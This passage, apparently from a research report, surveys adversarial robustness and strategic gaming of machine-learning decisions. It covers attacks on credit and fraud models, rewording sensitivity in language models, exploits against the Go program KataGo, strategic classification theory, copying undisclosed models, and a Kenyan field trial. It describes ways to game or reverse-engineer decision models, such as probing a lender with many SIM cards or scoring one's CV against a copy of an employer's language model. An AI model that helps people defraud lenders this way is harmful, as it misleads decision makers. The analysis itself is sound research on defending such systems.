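| Larger budget ($30 for payments, $10,000 for bots) | 56.6% | 85.4% |
| Must at least break even | 56.2% | 21.6% |
| No limit on cost | 68.2% | 87.0% |

For bots, the unrestricted figure greatly overstates how many accounts a sensible attacker would disguise. Most bot accounts could pass as human if the attacker spent enough, but only about a fifth could do so without losing money. Excluding attacks that lose money matters much less for fraudulent payments, because the useful changes are cheap.

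The averages also hide large differences between models. Attackers could disguise close to 100% of the payments from TabNet, a neural network designed for tables, at an average profit of $125 each. The success rate against logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, was at least 50 percentage points lower, though that model was right only 62% of the time before any attack. The researchers estimated the prices themselves, and some of their assumptions favor the attacker. In a third dataset, of home-loan applications, they assumed that applicants could alter 28 of the 33 features.

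A blunt defence is to delete every feature that an attacker can change. Kireev and colleagues measured what that costs:

| Task | Accuracy with all features | Accuracy without changeable features | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting bots | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| Spotting fraudulent payments | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Predicting home-loan repayment | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

Removing the features that people can alter barely hurts bot detection, but it eliminates about two-thirds of the home-loan model's advantage over guessing, so a lender has a reason to keep them. Adversarial training can do better than removal if it searches only for changes that would be profitable to the attacker. On the home loans, training against attackers who wanted a very large profit cut their success rate by 40% without hurting accuracy. Training against attackers with a fixed budget worked poorly when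 the attackers cared about profit instead, and in some settings it raised their profit.

Attacks can also be restricted to records that could exist. If Grace's file shows 40 calls made and 30 received, the total must be 70, and a lender's software may reject a file with any other total. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) defines such relationships for five datasets and counts an attack as successful only if the altered record obeys them. One dataset holds 1.2 million loans from Lending Club, an American online lender, and the attack could not change the features that the lender controls. The table shows the share of bad loans that five neural networks caught, before and after the attack.

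| Network | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With ordinary training and no attack, the five networks catch similar shares of bad loans, within about three percentage points, and a lender would see no important difference between them. Under attack, one still catches more than half of the bad loans and another catches none. Adversarial training greatly improved two networks' performance under attack, barely helped a third, and left the other two missing most bad loans even without an attack. The figures cover only bad loans, so TabTransformer's improvement from 69.5% to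 73.9% may just mean that it rejects more applicants, including good borrowers.

Some models in the benchmark were robust. The malware detectors caught at least 93% of malicious programs under attack with no special training. An attacker can't change most of their 24,222 features separately, because the features are linked by rules that a working program has to satisfy. Without those links, having far more features than the credit models should have made the detectors very easy to fool, since small changes to many weighted inputs add up.

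Simonetto and colleagues found that an attack that ignores such rules can make a model look safer, because it produces impossible records, which don't count. Among models with ordinary training, robustness against this kind of attack showed no relation to robustness against one that follows the rules. Kireev and colleagues saw something similar when they adapted PGD to their payments data. The adapted attack found fewer successful changes than their own method, and those changes cost more.

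*TabularBench* limits how far an attack can change an input, not how much money the attack can cost, and more recent work on lending has the same limitation. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) attacked models of loans between private individuals and found similar patterns of robustness on a second lender's data. It calls its attacks "stylised approximations" of real manipulation and leaves attacks with realistic budgets to future work.

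### Rewording a question

For text, testers usually keep the meaning fixed and change the wording, order or formatting. Models from around 2024 could be very sensitive to such changes. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) tested 26 paraphrases of an instruction. Changing word forms improved one large model's summarising by 23.6% but made two small models about 16% worse.

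Newer models look steadier when the question calls for a decision. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used 262 reworded prompts about what to deal with first and detected no reliable shift in any of four models, but cautioned that other rewordings might have an effect. Models also change some answers when the prompt stays the same, because they pick their words partly at random. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 medical dilemmas, each with two defensible recommendations, and asked 12 models each one ten times. A typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten on 82% of the dilemmas. On the rest, a different answer after a rewording might be due to chance.

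Models that solve a logic problem can still be inconsistent when it is reworded. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) restated problems with double negatives, in the passive voice and in other forms whose correct answers follow from the original's. GPT-5.4 solved 98.9% of the original problems but was consistent across all versions of a problem only 86.6% of the time. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini solved the same share of the originals but was consistent only 60.3% of the time, or 85.4% when it reasoned at length before answering. Many of the larger model's failures involved words such as "all" and "some". Without that category, and with extended reasoning switched on, the larger model was consistent 97.7% of the time.

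The effect on accuracy also depends on the kind of change. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), shuffling the premises of a problem changed GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Rewriting the premises completely lowered GPT-5's accuracy by a further 11.2 points. Part of that rewriting replaces a relation with its converse, as when "the lamp is in front of the chair" becomes "the chair is behind the lamp".

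Average accuracy can hide most of the changes in a model's answers. When the same researchers added irrelevant statements to the problems, 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's answers went from right to wrong and 14.6% went from wrong to right, so its overall score hardly changed. *perturber* (2026) describes a similar pattern for accidental slips, such as a typo, a doubled space or a commonly confused word. Swapping confusable words changed around fifty of each tested model's answers but left its accuracy almost the same. A lender that monitors only its overall error rate would miss these changes, but Grace cares about the one answer that concerns her.

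*SecJev* (2026) measured accuracy and consistency for small models that make security decisions. Paraphrasing the question lowered accuracy by less than one point, and the models gave the same answer 95% to 98% of the time. Reordering the options left 97% to 99% of answers unchanged. But on one task, detecting manipulated data, one model gave the same answer to only 77% of paraphrased questions, although its accuracy changed by one point.

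None of these rewordings was designed to get a particular decision, as an applicant's would be. The figures also don't cover language models that grade other people's answers. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies how sensitive those models are to the wording of their instructions.

### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak player

Go is a good place to test the hope that brittleness will fade as models get better, because the best programs are far stronger than any human. Two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and they capture a group of their opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program when the research began, learned by playing against itself. It picks each move by combining a neural network's evaluations with a search through possible continuations, and it plays better the more positions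 it searches.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat one fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The first version won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. Training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo.

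The researchers then gave KataGo a rule against passing too soon and trained a new opponent. This opponent got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo failed to defend until it was too late. The opponent won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans. Against the unpatched version searching ten million positions per move, it still won 72%.

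The trained opponent is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. It wins only by steering KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudges. The same strategy beat other superhuman programs without further training, so the weakness was not unique to one network. Human experts could also learn the strategy and win consistently without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training, and *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether that and other defences worked. The original opponent never beat the improved KataGo, but further training raised the opponent's win rate to 92%, using 8% of the computation spent on the defence. The team also ran nine rounds of adversarial training, in which the attacker and the defender took turns to improve. The table gives results against KataGo's own improved versions and against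 the model produced by the nine rounds.

| Defended program | Attacker | Positions searched per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring strategy, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
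| After nine rounds | New attacker that had not taken part | 512 | 81% |

The defences helped somewhat. After nine rounds the program beat every earlier attacker at normal search depths, and win rates against it fell as it searched more. But training a new attacker took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program. Most of the new strategies were variations on the ring that a human would find no harder to answer than the first. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which ring attacks also beat. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play training, in which a program faces only opponents that play as it does.

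### Worst cases and ordinary use

The image, credit and Go figures show what a determined search can find. Most of the searches had help that a loan applicant lacks, such as the model's weights or unlimited queries of its scores. The figures don't show how often the models fail on ordinary inputs. KataGo is still far better than any human against opponents who play normal Go, and an image classifier with 0% robust accuracy may correctly label 95% of ordinary pictures. An organisation that expects no attackers would lose accuracy by choosing a robust image model.

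The rewording studies come closer to ordinary use because each tries a few natural variations instead of searching for the worst one. Their figures are therefore low estimates of the failures such a search could find. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) gives an idea of the gap for GPT-4.1, an older model, on short factual questions. The model answered 38.3% of the questions correctly in their original wording. Paraphrasing turned 11.3% of those right answers wrong, but the model answered only 25.0% of all the questions correctly in every wording, so about a third of the right answers failed at least once.

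The chance of changing a decision by rewording the input repeatedly depends on whether the same cases flip each time. If a rewording flips 3% of decisions and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 versions has a 46% chance of at least one flip. If the same few borderline cases flip every time, the chance stays close to 3% for a typical person, however many versions they try.

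## How does brittleness lower the cost of gaming a decision?

A borrower can exploit a model's strong reaction to an input only if she has the means to change that input. Working out what she gains requires describing her choices as well as the score, which research on strategic classification does by treating the decision as a game.

### The game

Hardt and colleagues describe a two-player game in which a decision maker publishes a rule that accepts some people and rejects others. Each person reads the rule and may then change her features, at a cost that depends on both her original and her new features. The decision maker succeeds when the rule gives the decision that was right for the person's original features. The person wants to be accepted at the lowest cost, and her best response is the change that leaves her best off.

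Hardt and colleagues count rejection as −1 and acceptance as +1, so acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection to everyone. Someone the rule already accepts changes nothing. Someone it rejects looks for the lowest-cost change that would get her accepted, and makes it if it costs less than 2. Otherwise she changes nothing, because a change that falls short of acceptance has no benefit.

Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other reacts. The decision maker can predict how people would react to each possible rule, then choose the one that does best after they react, which is called a strategy-robust rule. Hardt and colleagues proved that finding even a nearly optimal one is NP-hard for some kinds of cost, so no known method can always do it quickly. The problem becomes manageable when each position has its own price, regardless of how a person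 reached it. For example, going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 more.

"Strategic Classification" also tests its method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using rough estimates of the revenue a spammer would lose by altering a review. The method beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming and the estimates were quite inaccurate.

### What it costs to move a score

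*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) uses a version of the game that can be solved by hand. Suppose the lender sets each loan in proportion to a weighted sum of features, with weights β. A borrower's natural features, x, are those she would have if nothing depended on them. Moving feature k by m from its natural value costs her ½c_k m². Because the cost grows with the square of m, the first few extra calls cost almost nothing and later ones cost more and more.

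Moving feature k by m earns her β_k m, so her net benefit is β_k m − ½c_k m². She should keep going until the next bit of movement costs as much as it earns, which happens when c_k m = β_k, or m = β_k/c_k. If C is the table of costs for all the features, her best response is

x* = x + C⁻¹β

and her score rises by G = β′C⁻¹β, which multiplies each feature's move by its weight and adds up the results. When the cost of moving one feature doesn't depend on the others, G is the sum of β_k²/c_k. She spends ½G worth of effort to get it.

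G also determines the cost of gaming a yes-or-no decision. The least costly way to raise a score by s is to move the features in the same proportions as before, which costs s²/(2G). Doubling G therefore halves the cost of closing any given gap to the cut-off.

Brittleness affects G because a score that reacts strongly to a feature has a large weight on it, and G depends on the squared weights. But multiplying every weight by ten doesn't make a model easier to game if the lender adjusts loan sizes to match the tenfold wider spread of scores. A fair comparison between models therefore has to hold the spread of scores fixed.

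### Does having more inputs make gaming cheaper?

Suppose the inputs are independent, and each input and the score have a standard deviation of 1, so the squared weights add up to 1. A cost parameter of 4 means that moving an input by one standard deviation costs the borrower 2, twice the benefit of a one-standard-deviation rise in the score.

| Inputs to the score | Rise in score from the best response (G) | Cost of raising the score by 1 |
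|---|---|---|
| One input, weight 1, cost 4 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| 100 inputs, weight 0.1 each, cost 4 each | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| 100 inputs, weight 0.1 each, half at cost 4 and half at cost 0.5 | 1.125 | 0.44 |

With a single input, the borrower moves that input by 0.25. With 100 equally costly inputs, she moves each by 0.025, which adds 0.0025 to the score per input and the same 0.25 in total. In the last row, she moves each of the fifty cheap inputs by 0.2, which adds 0.02 per input and 1 in total. The fifty expensive inputs add 0.125 in total.

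The first two rows match because G is an average of 1/c_k, weighted by the squared weights. Adding inputs with the same cost leaves the average unchanged, while adding inputs with lower costs raises it. If evening calls cost less to change than earnings, a model of phone records is easier to game than a model of payslips because of that lower cost, not because of the number of phone features.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that small changes to a thousand inputs add up to a large shift in the score, because an attacker on an image classifier can make any change within the limit freely. The number of inputs also matters a great deal for a borrower if some changes take no effort, or if she falsifies her records by too little for the lender to notice.

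A fixed cost per change has the opposite effect. Suppose that attending to an input costs the borrower 0.002, on top of the cost of moving it. A single input at cost 4 is still worth moving, because the net benefit before the fixed cost is 0.125. With 100 inputs at the same cost, each change would bring only 0.00125, so she leaves them all alone. Cofone and Strandburg have this situation in mind when they argue that coordinating many changes is difficult. But if half of the 100 inputs cost 0.5 instead, changing each of those brings 0.01, so she changes all fifty and raises her score by 1.

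Correlated inputs can greatly lower the cost of gaming. Suppose the score is again based on the difference between texts sent and texts received, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. The weights must then be about 2.24 and −2.24 for the score to have a standard deviation of 1. If both features still cost 4, G is 2.5, ten times the figure for one input, and raising the score by 1 costs only 0.20. The model is brittle here because it reacts strongly to a pattern that rarely occurs naturally, and a borrower can produce that pattern on purpose.

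The costs of moving different inputs can also interact. For example, someone who makes more calls raises her total talk time without trying. With two equally weighted, independent inputs at cost 4, G is 0.25, but it doubles to 0.5 if moving both together costs half as much as moving them separately.

### Why unequal costs do the damage

If everyone faces the same costs, everyone's score rises by the same amount, G. The lender can subtract G from each score to recover the original ranking. Borrowers have wasted some effort, and anyone who didn't game has fallen behind, but the scores predict repayment as well as before.

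In practice, the cost of gaming differs from person to person. A student with a free afternoon can send forty texts more easily than a nurse on a double shift. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ in both their natural behaviour and their gaming ability, meaning how easily they can change that behaviour. Someone who sees only the resulting behaviour can't tell how much of it comes from each, so a high score might belong to a good borrower or to a skilled gamer.

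Suppose natural scores have a standard deviation of 1, half of the borrowers can't game at all, and the other half each gain 2 points. If gaming ability is unrelated to the natural score, gaming doubles the variance of the scores, and the correlation between the score the lender sees and the natural score drops from 1 to 0.71. If the loans become twice as valuable, each gamer gains 4 points instead of 2, and the correlation falls to 0.45. Frankel and Kartik show that, in their model, behaviour generally becomes more informative about gaming ability and less informative about natural behaviour as the stakes rise. They also find that showing people's behaviour to additional observers can make it less informative for the existing ones. If a second lender starts using phone records, for example, the first lender's scores may get worse, because borrowers have more reason to change their phone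 use.

Björkegren and colleagues simulate a bad case of gaming with 10,000 people and three behaviours. The first behaviour predicts the outcome far better than the other two but also costs the least to change. Half of the people can change their behaviour at a tenth of the others' cost, and the decision maker doesn't know who they are. Everyone then responds to the decision rule in the way that serves them best.

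| Rule | Average squared error on the data used to fit it | Average squared error once people respond |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Refitted on the gamed data | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Refitted a second time | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Strategy-robust | 7.27 | 6.86 |

Under the ordinary regression, the scores of people with high gaming costs rise by about 9 points and those of people with low gaming costs by about 91, while the outcome itself has a standard deviation of about 3. Subtracting the average rise would still leave every score about 41 points too high or too low, an average squared error of about 1,665. Refitting doesn't help either, because the refitted rule relies on behaviours that people hadn't been gaming. They start gaming those, and then the first behaviour looks predictive again. The rule was still changing back and forth after a thousand rounds, though Björkegren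 and colleagues note that refitting settles in some other cases.

The strategy-robust rule cuts the weight on the first behaviour from 3.01 to 0.29. It is much worse on the original data but holds up when people respond. Its error of 6.86 still isn't very good, since giving everyone the same average score would produce an error of about 10. The simulation also assumes that the decision maker knows the true spread of costs, which a real lender would have to estimate.

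Simplifying a model in the usual way can make it easier to game. LASSO is a fitting method that penalises large weights and drops the inputs that contribute least. In one simulation, it kept the more predictive input and dropped one that was harder to game, because it assumes that behaviour will not change.

Differences in how easily people can game a score don't always hurt the lender. If the people who find gaming easy also tend to repay, a gamed score carries useful information about repayment, and the strategy-robust method gives more weight to the features they can change. Incoming calls might be an example, if people with many friends willing to call them can also borrow from those friends in an emergency.

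All of this assumes that people work out their best response and act on it. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, argue that many won't. Some people dread the cost of gaming more than they value its benefit, others don't bother because they feel too far from approval, and others overestimate a small chance of success. A lender that expects gaming which never happens will set its cut-off too high. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, the right cut-off is the average score, and nobody games. If the lender raises the cut-off by 0.25 standard deviations to allow for gaming, it wrongly rejects about 10% of all applicants. If it raises the cut-off by 1.125 standard deviations, it wrongly rejects about 37%. If people game more than the lender expects, its cut-off will be too low. Lv and colleagues prove that either kind of misjudgement can reduce accuracy, but their proof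 doesn't show how often real applicants behave in these ways.

### Non-linear models

With a linear rule, everyone who games the decision moves in the same direction, straight towards the cut-off. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*, study what happens when the approval boundary is curved. They assume the cost of a change equals the distance moved and everyone values approval equally, so each person will move up to the same distance R to be approved.

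For a linear rule, gaming moves the effective boundary outwards by R, and the lender can undo this by moving its published boundary the other way. For a curved rule, gaming also changes the boundary's shape. If the rule approves everyone inside a circle of radius r, gaming expands the circle to radius r + R. If it rejects everyone inside the circle, gaming shrinks the circle to radius r − R, or eliminates it if r is smaller than R, because everyone inside can get out. In general, gaming changes a boundary's curvature from κ to κ/(1 + Rκ), where κ is 1/r for an approval circle and −1/r for a rejection circle.

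Gaming makes some rules impossible to enforce. A lender might want to approve only a small group of people with a very specific profile, but anyone within a distance R of an approved profile can copy it, so no published rule can keep the approved group smaller than a ball of radius R. Neural networks can fit almost any boundary when people don't change their data in response to the rule, but Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld prove that they lose this ability when people do. Gaming can also make some models easier to learn, because some rules that would otherwise approve different people end up approving the same ones.

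Brittleness also makes gaming easier because an erratic model may approve people in small pockets scattered among the rejections. If few past borrowers fell into these pockets, they would hardly affect the lender's error rate. Once people respond to the model, everyone within reach of a pocket moves into it. With ten features, if people can move a distance R, a pocket of radius R draws from a region of radius 2R, which has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the volume. The number who move in depends on how many people are nearby, but it could be far more than the lender expected from its test.

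Researchers also find it harder to compute how people would respond to such a model than to a linear rule, because there is no formula for the best response and a yes-or-no decision has no slope for a computer to follow. A common workaround is to have simulated people follow the slope of the underlying score instead. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2025), in *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers*, found that this method makes some people move further than they need to and leaves others unmoved who could have gamed the decision at an acceptable cost. Their own method searches directly for the lowest-cost change that gets a person approved. It penalizes trial changes that fall short of approval or cost more than approval is worth, and it adjusts the penalties as it searches. It reproduced the exact best responses on a small linear example, but for other models it may find only a good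 response, not the best one.

In a test on Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset for predicting which borrowers will get into financial difficulty, a linear model was right 59.0% of the time before gaming and 50.3% after. A small neural network was much more accurate before gaming, but gaming also reduced its accuracy to about 50%.

| How the neural network was trained | Accuracy with no gaming | Accuracy after gaming | Share of people who flipped their decision |
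|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.6% | 50.0% | 61.2% |
| Training against the computed responses | 62.5% | 54.3% | 69.6% |

Training against the responses helped a little, but it lowered accuracy by 11 points on people who don't game and increased the number of people who gamed successfully. The network is trained on the assumption that good borrowers will game, so some of them have to do it to get the approval they deserve. Geary and colleagues acknowledge this burden and say that nobody has found an adequate solution. The figures don't show what real borrowers would do, because the method measures the cost of a change by its distance, regardless of which feature changes.

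Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026), in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, go further by accounting during training for how people's responses shift each time the weights change. Their earlier approach treated the responses as fixed at each step, then recomputed them. They report higher accuracy under gaming on several real datasets. They also give a way to compare methods for computing responses when the true best response is unknown. Among methods that never wrongly identify someone as able to game the model, the better one finds more people who can.

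### Wanting any error and wanting one outcome

Gaming and sabotage can exploit the same weakness but cause very different numbers of errors. Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores above 0. There are equal numbers of good and bad borrowers, and their scores follow bell curves centred on 1 and −1 respectively, each with a standard deviation of 1.

| Who moves the scores | Good borrowers rejected | Bad borrowers approved | Overall error |
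|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| A saboteur, who moves every score by 1 towards a mistake | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Borrowers, who each raise their own score by 1 | 2% | 50% | 26% |
| The same borrowers, after the lender raises its cut-off by 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Good borrowers who game the rule help the lender, because some of them would otherwise have been rejected by mistake. The lender can undo the remaining damage from gaming by raising its cut-off. This doesn't work against the saboteur, who has made the two groups' scores identical. The lender will usually do worse against real borrowers than in the last row, because they don't all raise their scores by the same amount.

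Defending a model against attacks that nobody will attempt can needlessly lower its accuracy. Ehrenberg and colleagues found that training their image classifier against every possible error lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures by about 13 points. They propose training only against opponents whose goals seem plausible. A seller in an online market, for instance, will try to make a product look more expensive, not cheaper. Designers who guess the goals correctly can keep more of the ordinary accuracy, but the classifier is less protected against opponents whose goals they leave out. For a lender this guess is easy, since every applicant wants approval.

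### Finding a weakness in a model nobody has published

The best response assumes that the borrower knows the weights, but most lenders don't publish them. There are several ways around this.

One way to learn how a lender decides is to apply repeatedly and see what happens. If a linear score has 1,000 inputs and the lender shows applicants their scores, 1,001 applications are enough to work out every weight, because each one after the first can change a single input. Grace can't apply for a thousand loans, but she only needs to find one change that works. Björkegren and colleagues recount a 2015 Bloomberg report about a con man who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's approvals over several months. He then took $30,000 from the lender in one day and disappeared.

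Someone who collects enough examples of applicants and the decisions they received can also train a model to imitate the lender's, look for weaknesses in the copy and try them on the original. Adversarial examples made for one image classifier often fool another, so this can work even when the copy is imperfect.

Applicants may also learn the rule itself, through a leak or because the law requires the lender to explain its decisions. In a field experiment in Kenya, disclosing an ordinary learned rule in full made it noticeably less accurate.

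If an employer screens applications with a commercial language model, an applicant can now use the same model to score her own CV, rewrite it and keep the version that scores best. She makes no extra queries to the employer, who has no way of noticing. Suppose that rewording shifts the CV's score at random, with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 20 versions will score about 1.9 above average on her copy of the model. The employer's scores will differ from hers because the employer will have given the model different instructions. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, she can expect to keep about half of the gain. Her advantage therefore depends on how similar the two set-ups are and how much irrelevant changes move the model's score.

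### How much secrecy protects

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, proved that if a defender can efficiently learn a classifier from data, an attacker can efficiently learn to copy it. The defender uses a learning method that finds a nearly optimal classifier within some family of models. The attacker runs the same method on typical inputs labeled with the classifier's decisions. Because the defender's classifier belongs to the family, at least one member matches those decisions perfectly, so the method will find one that matches them almost perfectly. Copying a lender's classifier is in this sense easier than predicting repayment, because repayment depends partly on luck, while the lender's decisions follow a fixed rule.

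In tests on email with two standard types of spam filter, the copies were good. They were better for the more effective type, because an effective learning method works just as well for the attacker.

The theorem has limits for lending. It guarantees a good copy only when the attacker has plenty of examples, as Vorobeychik and Li point out. The attacker must also see the same features as the lender, which is hard if they include records held by a phone company. Brittle models add a further problem, because the copy matches the original on typical inputs, drawn from the same population as the examples, but someone who games the model deliberately submits an unusual input. A copy could match the lender's model on 99% of ordinary applicants and still be wrong about which odd pattern of calls produces a high score. The copy is more likely to reveal a weakness that comes from a real pattern in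 the data than one that comes from a quirk of the lender's model.

Vorobeychik and Li also considered a defender who chooses at random between two classifiers for each case. If the classifiers disagree on 10% of cases and the defender picks each one half the time, the attacker's best single copy will be wrong 5% of the time. But two accurate classifiers rarely disagree, so randomising between them offers little protection. A lender that randomised would also sometimes give different answers to identical applicants, which would be hard to justify to those it rejected.

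Cofone and Strandburg think that officials and companies overstate the danger of disclosure. Agencies and firms often cite gaming as a reason for secrecy. The American tax authority, for instance, keeps secret both the formula it uses to choose returns for audit and the resulting scores. Cofone and Strandburg reply that disclosure leads to harmful gaming only when the rule uses loose proxies, people can change those proxies, the change is worth making, and the resulting decision is wrong. Many features fail one of these conditions. An applicant for a shelf-stacking job can't become taller after learning that the employer prefers tall people. A drug smuggler could avoid suspicion by buying plane tickets two weeks ahead with a credit card, but this may defeat the purpose of paying cash at the last minute.

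They also argue that disclosure can be partial. A lender can safely reveal which outcome its model predicts, and usually where its data come from. Even when applicants learn something about the features, incomplete information makes gaming less attractive because the attempt might fail.

The cost model shows how much this uncertainty reduces gaming. Suppose a borrower knows how large each weight is but guesses its direction correctly only three times out of four. The expected benefit of any move is half what it would be with full knowledge, so she moves each feature half as far, and her expected gain is a quarter of G. For the score with 100 inputs, half of them cheap, the gain falls from 1.125 to 0.28, about the same as the 0.25 she would get from a fully published score whose inputs all cost 4. Using inputs that are costly to change also reduces gaming and, unlike secrecy, still works if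 someone leaks the formula.

Cofone and Strandburg's argument is convincing for features like income and height, and for people who work alone. It is weaker for a model with many inputs that are easy to change, and weaker still when people share what they learn. Suppose it takes $1,000 worth of effort to find a trick that gets someone a loan worth $100 to them. No borrower would do this alone, but if 500 borrowers split the effort, it costs each of them $2. Vorobeychik and Li's theorem matters most when people cooperate, because a group can pool its applications to get the many examples that copying a model requires. Sharing helps only if the trick also works for other people, which is less certain for an erratic model than for a linear score.

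## What happened when people were paid to game a learned rule?

Björkegren and colleagues tested these ideas on people in Nairobi. They built an app that guessed facts about its users from how they used their phones, and they paid the users according to the guesses. They told some users exactly how the guessing worked. As far as they know, no one had previously tested a strategy-robust rule on people with a reason to game it.

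### An app modelled on digital lenders

The team worked with the Busara Center, which runs behavioural research in Nairobi, and enrolled 1,557 adults who owned smartphones. The team's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists describe randomised trials in advance, gave a planned sample of about 1,200, but a larger budget allowed more.

Each participant installed an app called Smart Sensing, which ran in the background and logged calls, texts, app use, battery level, wifi connections and location. The team computed over 1,000 features from these logs. Digital lenders collect similar data, and by one estimate from the time, 27% of Kenyan adults had a digital loan outstanding. Financial regulations prevented the team from making loans, so it paid cash rewards instead. Every Wednesday the app offered each participant a new challenge, and a week later the team sent the earnings by mobile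 money. One Kenyan shilling was worth about one US cent.

Participants also completed a survey about their income, marital status and technical skills, and took a test of non-verbal reasoning. From the results, the team knew what each person's reward ought to be. Real lenders can't always tell gaming from improvement, but the team could, because sending fewer texts for a week doesn't raise anyone's income or reasoning score. Any change that participants made to win a reward was therefore gaming.

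### Putting a price on each behaviour

The team spent the first 19 weeks measuring how hard it was for participants to change their behaviour. In some weeks a participant received a flat payment whatever she did, so the team could see how she normally behaved. In others the app paid her for one specific behaviour, for example 3 shillings for each text sent after 6pm. The team drew the rate at random from six levels, two of which were negative, so some people lost money for each text or call.

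Rates were assigned at random, so people offered a high rate were otherwise similar to those offered a low one, and any difference in their behaviour is the effect of the money. Under the best-response formula, a person paid β per unit changes a behaviour by β/c, so the cost parameter c is the rate divided by the change it causes. The table shows some of the estimates from the August 2026 appendix by Björkegren and colleagues, with the weekly change each implies for a payment of one US cent per unit.

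| Behaviour | Cost parameter | Change for one cent per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.17 |
| How much the number of texts sent varies between weekdays | 28.15 | 0.04 |

Texts were far easier to change than calls, and outgoing calls were easier to change than incoming ones. Measures of variability, such as how much talk time differs from day to day, were harder to change than simple counts or averages. Texts received were almost as easy to change as texts sent, which is surprising if people had to ask others to text them. Perhaps such favours are easy to get. People who were paid for missed incoming calls sent more texts, and the researchers suggest that they were asking their contacts to ring them.

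The costs are hard to compare across different units, because one call and one second of average call length are not changes of the same size. Some of the highest estimates are also hard to believe. Taken literally, the cost parameter for using the Twitter app at least once in a week implies more than $1,800 worth of effort. The fitting method is designed to push uncertain costs upwards, so a behaviour that people barely changed during the trial can end up with a very high cost. But people may not have changed it because they didn't understand the offer or didn't have an account. A lender that treated such a feature as impossible to fake would be taking a risk.

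People also differed in how easily they could game the rules. Those who rated their technical skills as advanced or better found it 9% easier than the others. Most of the variation was unrelated to this rating, and someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. The behaviours that were easiest to change also varied the most between people, and this kind of unequal gaming scrambles a lender's ranking of borrowers.

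Two checks supported the cost model. Behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the rate, as the formula predicts, although people responded less to penalties than to rewards. Paying for one behaviour usually had no detectable effect on the others, so the team set those interactions to zero.

### Fitting a rule that expects a response

The standard rule came from LASSO. If y is the reward a person ought to get and x her natural behaviour, LASSO chooses the intercept α and the weights β that minimise

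average of (y − α − β′x)² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the weights),

where λ sets how heavy the penalty is. The penalty treats a text and a call alike, however easy either is to fake.

The strategy-robust rule minimises the same expression with x replaced by x + C⁻¹β, the behaviour people will choose once the rule is in force. The weights now appear twice because they both determine the reward for a given behaviour and give people a reason to change what they do.

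With a single feature, the predicted reward is α + βx + γβ²/c, where β is the feature's weight, γ is a person's gaming ability, and c measures how hard the feature is to change. Doubling the weight doubles the useful part, βx, but quadruples the part that comes from gaming. Because γ differs between people, gaming adds noise that the intercept can't absorb, so the fit reduces the weight until any further reduction would lose more signal than it removes noise. The resulting weight is smaller when the feature is easier to change. The decision maker doesn't know any individual's γ, so the method averages over many random draws from its estimated distribution.

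Both kinds of rule used at most three features so participants could read them on a small screen. The table shows the two rules for guessing who had a high income, with weights in shillings per action.

| Behaviour | Cost parameter | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call made | 0.480 | +0.63 | +0.54 |
| Text sent | 0.035 | −0.40 | −0.11 |
| Text received | 0.037 | +0.07 | not used |
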